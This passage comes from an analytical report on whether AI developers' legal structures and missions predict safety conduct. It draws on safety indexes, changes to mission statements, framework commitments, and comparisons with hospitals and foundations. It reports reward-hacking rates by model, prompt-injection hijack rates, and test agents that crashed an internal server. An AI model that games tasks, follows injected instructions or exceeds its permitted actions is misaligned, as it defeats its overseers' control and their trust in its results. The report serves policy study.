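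Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker of how models behave as agents, which the safety start-up Gray Swan published in December 2026. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's best models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

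These results correspond well to the developers' legal forms, but Google did best on another test. Attackers who hid instructions in the material a model was reading took control of two Gemini 4 models only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, also co-founded Gray Swan, which creates a conflict of interest. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

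The best evidence that mission and structure predict conduct comes from decisions that gave up speed or revenue. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced delays while Google went on releasing models, and Anthropic gave up military business to keep two restrictions. The best evidence against the claim is how OpenAI handled the months before the Hugging Face attack, when the mission-only rule for its directors was in force. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test of its agents but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later.

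Another useful measure is how well developers protect employees who report dangers, because a restraining body can act only on what it learns. The Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies out of 10 and gave Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Its experts also thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fell short of their policies. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers four months later.

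### Mission wording and promises over time

American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax filing. Simon Willison's history of OpenAI's mission statement collects these filings. The 2016 version promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and to share plans openly. The passage about sharing disappeared in 2018. In 2021, OpenAI stopped talking about helping the world build safe AI and wrote that it would develop and deploy safe AI itself. The following year it added the word "safely" to its main goal. The 2024 version contains neither "safely" nor the phrase about financial return.

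The wording of OpenAI's mission statement has been a poor guide to its conduct. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, but for another four years it still described itself as free from the need for financial return. The word "safely" appeared in its tax return for the year it launched ChatGPT without telling its board beforehand. After deleting the word, the company withheld a finished model on safety grounds.

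Promises about conduct are more informative, and developers have moved in both directions.

| Developer | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Limited its promise to pause to times when it has a significant lead | Promised outside reviews of whether it follows its framework |
| OpenAI | Reserved the right to relax safeguards if a rival does; wrote in its framework for regulators that it "may" seek outside input | Broadened its safety tests and its use of outside testers |
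| Google DeepMind | Dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework | Added manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework |
| Meta | Retreated from its commitment to pause | Described threats in more detail; offered rewards for finding flaws linked to catastrophic risks |
| xAI | Removed specific danger thresholds that its draft framework contained | Published a final framework |

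All four leading developers weakened their promise to pause, which is probably the promise that matters most to rivals. Only two of the four had restraining structures. One of the Institute's experts thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

xAI's change was the most convenient for the company. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, was already better at hacking than the draft thresholds allowed. The final framework, without those thresholds, came out the next month. Written promises can also go unchecked for long periods. By May 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to outside reviews of compliance, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out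 that it was often unclear whether developers followed their frameworks at all.

### Hospitals and foundation-owned companies

Other industries have far more organisations to compare than AI does. Devereaux and colleagues (2002), in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, combined 15 observational studies covering more than 26,000 American hospitals and 38 million patients. Adults were 2% more likely to die in private for-profit hospitals than in private nonprofit ones (plausible range 0.3% to 3.8%). If 50 in every 1,000 patients die at a nonprofit hospital, that means 51 at a for-profit one. The same group found an 8% difference between for-profit and nonprofit kidney dialysis centres.

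Money can still strongly influence nonprofits. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), the economist Mark Duggan studied a Californian programme that paid hospitals more for treating poor patients. Private nonprofit hospitals responded just as for-profit ones did, by seeking out the most profitable of these patients.

Industrial foundations, which own businesses, are closer to OpenAI's arrangement. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Such patient owners might help a developer accept a delay. But a foundation can also push for speed. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk's shares and about 77% of its votes. In October 2025 it forced a change of chairman and most independent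 directors because it thought the board had responded too slowly to the American market.

The comparison with AI has limits. Hospitals work under detailed safety rules that every competitor must follow, and none of them is trying to win a whole industry before its rivals do. A nonprofit hospital also doesn't need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars. A careless hospital harms its own patients, while a dangerous AI model could harm people who never used it. A nonprofit hospital may earn patients' trust by being careful, but the incentive to earn customers' trust would do less to protect people who aren't customers.

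A stronger version of the claim is that profit itself is the problem. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developing AI in an economy devoted to endless growth makes social, environmental and existential harm more likely. It proposes reforming businesses and treating AI as a commons, a resource that people govern together. The argument implies that developers would serve people's needs better if they depended less on growth.

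The hospital evidence gives this modest support, but the evidence from AI developers is mixed at best. DeepSeek became known while funded by its founder's hedge fund, without outside investors demanding growth, and it scored 0.47 in the safety index. Anthropic scored highest, although its spending commitments depend on continued growth. Every developer in the index operates in an economy that rewards growth, so comparing them can't test what O'Neill and colleagues say about the economy as a whole.

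### Two unusual companies out of nine

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places in the index, but this is limited evidence for the claim. In a random ranking, the chance of that result is one in 36 among all nine companies, but one in six among the four large American developers at the top of the table. The two companies also aren't independent examples, because Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI and brought many of its ideas about safety with them.

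Founders who worry about AI are more likely to choose an unusual legal structure, and also more likely to hire safety researchers and publish test results. Structure and conduct would then be correlated even if structure had no effect on conduct. Commercial position could also affect conduct, whatever a company's mission. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from their models, so a safety scandal would probably hurt them more than it would hurt Google, which also has a search business. This gives them more reason to protect a reputation for being careful.

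A rival that only wants to predict how a developer will behave can use the developer's legal structure as a clue, even if the structure just reflects what the founders care about. But a lawmaker who wants to make every developer adopt such a structure needs to know that the structure itself changes behaviour, because the law would also apply to founders who would never have chosen it.

Companies that change their structure while keeping the same leaders offer a better test, but the available cases are poor. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, but the winter edition already covered its new structure. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while Mark Zuckerberg's control stayed the same. xAI dropped its benefit corporation status before the first edition of the index, so there is no earlier score to compare. In May 2025 it was still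 describing itself to a court as a benefit corporation.
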